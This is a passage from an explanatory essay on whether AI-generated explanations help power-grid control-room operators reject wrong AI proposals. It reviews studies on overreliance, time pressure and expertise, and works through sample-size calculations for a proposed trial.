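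An explanation can also mislead the person who checks it. According to *AI Knows Best?*, when the AI's decision was right but its explanation was flawed, most people tried to make sense of the explanation instead of doubting the decision. Misleading images were often more persuasive than errors in text. A clear network diagram based on wrong data could mislead an operator in the same way.

Even when advice is easy to check, operators still have to check it. One approach is to make accepting advice take more effort, for instance by asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's. Mishra and colleagues note that such methods reduce overreliance but take more work. An operator could do this for a day-ahead plan, but probably not for every proposal during a storm.

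A different solution is to collect the person's and the AI's judgments independently and use a tiebreak when they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this method with AI advice that came with explanations, in a reanalysis of 16 experimental conditions involving 1,423 people. The independent method was more accurate in 11 conditions, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. In a control room, a second operator could settle disagreements about planned switching, if there was time and the second operator didn't automatically side with the AI.

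### How well do these results apply to grids?

Grid operators know much more about their work than most people know about used-car prices, and they can check claims with load-flow software. Explanations they can check might therefore help them more than they help the public. But expertise can make explanations unnecessary. In *Beyond AI advice*, expert dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with advice alone. The paper on the reinforcement-learning policy cites an earlier finding that explanations can even make experts perform worse, possibly because they disrupt an already efficient way of working.

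Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) reviewed 44 articles on controlled experiments in which experts used AI support and found too little research to say how the support affected psychological load. The lower workload in the air traffic experiment is a useful early result, but it only weakly supports claims about night shifts at a TSO.

Time pressure probably makes the problem worse. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites evidence that people under time pressure may follow AI blindly, which makes them faster but less accurate. Explanations also take time to read. In the experiment with persuasive explanations, response times became longer and varied more, and that variation matters when an operator has a fixed veto window.

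Suppose operators have eight minutes to check a proposal and need five on average, with a standard deviation of one minute. If the times follow a bell curve, about 1 check in 740 takes too long. If an explanation raises the average to six minutes and the standard deviation to two, about 1 in 6 takes too long. A study that reported only average times could miss this increase, because the average would still be two minutes under the limit.

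Wrong advice is also much more common in experiments than it should be on a grid. Mishra and colleagues' participants received it in a quarter of cases, so they may have rejected more of it than operators would in daily work.

Suitable simulators already exist. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe the same 92-person chemical-plant experiment as *Managing the unexpected*. Participants, most of them students, trained for 30 to 45 minutes and then dealt with three equipment failures. They were split into four groups, each with one more form of support than the one before, and only the fourth received AI advice. *Exploring the Influence* reports only how participants rated their support and leaves the analysis of their performance for later.

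That design can test whether advice helps but not whether explanations help, because no two groups received the same advice, one with reasons and one without. A fifth group could have provided this comparison. Grid researchers could use the same approach in a TSO's training simulator.

### A trial large enough to give an answer

In a trial, each operator could judge 30 proposals, six of them wrong. All operators would see the same proposals and loadings and have the same load-flow program. Half the operators would also see an explanation that gives the agent's selection rule, the data it lacked and the failure that most limits each option.

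The six wrong proposals should contain different errors. Two could ignore a maintenance crew, two could leave a failure out of the N-1 calculation, and two could use an outdated measurement that the explanation doesn't reveal. The last pair would show whether the explanation makes operators less careful about errors it doesn't mention.

The main result would be the share of wrong proposals that operators reject. Suppose this is 40% without explanations, as in Mishra and colleagues' experiment, and the trial has to detect a rise to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the two-sided 5% significance level, the number of judgments needed in each group is:

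7.85 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² = 94.2, or 95 after rounding up

A smaller improvement would be much harder to detect. A rise from 40% to 50% would need about 385 judgments per group.

The figure of 95 is too low if each operator's decisions tend to be alike. The within-operator correlation measures this, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical decisions. If it is 0.2 and each operator judges six wrong proposals, the number of judgments has to increase by a factor of:

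1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2

Each group then needs 190 judgments. At six per operator, that is 32 operators per group, or 64 in total. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption that a pilot study should check. With a correlation of 0.1, the trial would need 24 operators per group, and with 0.4 it would need 48.

Giving each operator more cases has limited benefit because the extra judgments come from the same people. With 12 wrong proposals per operator instead of six, the trial would still need 26 operators per group.

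TenneT has eight GridOptions users, which is probably too few to run this trial alone. Eight TSOs could each provide eight operators and randomly assign four to each group, so that a difference between companies would not be mistaken for an effect of the explanations. The operators could work on cases from their own grids, as long as both groups at each TSO had the same cases.

A crossover trial needs fewer people, because each operator judges some proposals with explanations and others without. This removes much of the difference between cautious and trusting operators. With six wrong proposals in each condition and the same correlation, the number of operators is:

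94.2 × (1 − 0.2) ÷ 6 = 12.6, or 13 after rounding up

The calculation assumes that explanations help all operators about equally, so a real trial should include more than 13 operators. Each operator would judge 60 proposals in total, which would take five hours at five minutes per proposal.

Haag excluded studies of this kind from the meta-analysis because what people learn in one condition can affect how they perform in the other. For example, an operator might learn from an explanation that the agent has no access to work permits. The operator would then look for permits in the unexplained cases too, and the explanation would seem less useful than it was. Half the operators should therefore start without explanations, and the researchers should check whether the order affected the results.

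The trial also has to measure how often operators reject the 24 right proposals. With 64 operators in two separate groups and the same correlation, it could reliably detect a rise in needless rejections from 10% to about 22%, but it could miss a smaller one. If an agent is wrong in 5% of cases, rejecting 60% of wrong proposals instead of 40% would catch 10 more mistakes per 1,000 proposals, while rejecting 15% of right proposals instead of 10% would add about 48 needless rejections. The researchers should therefore publish both rates with their margins of error, so that each TSO can weigh missed mistakes against needless rejections for itself.
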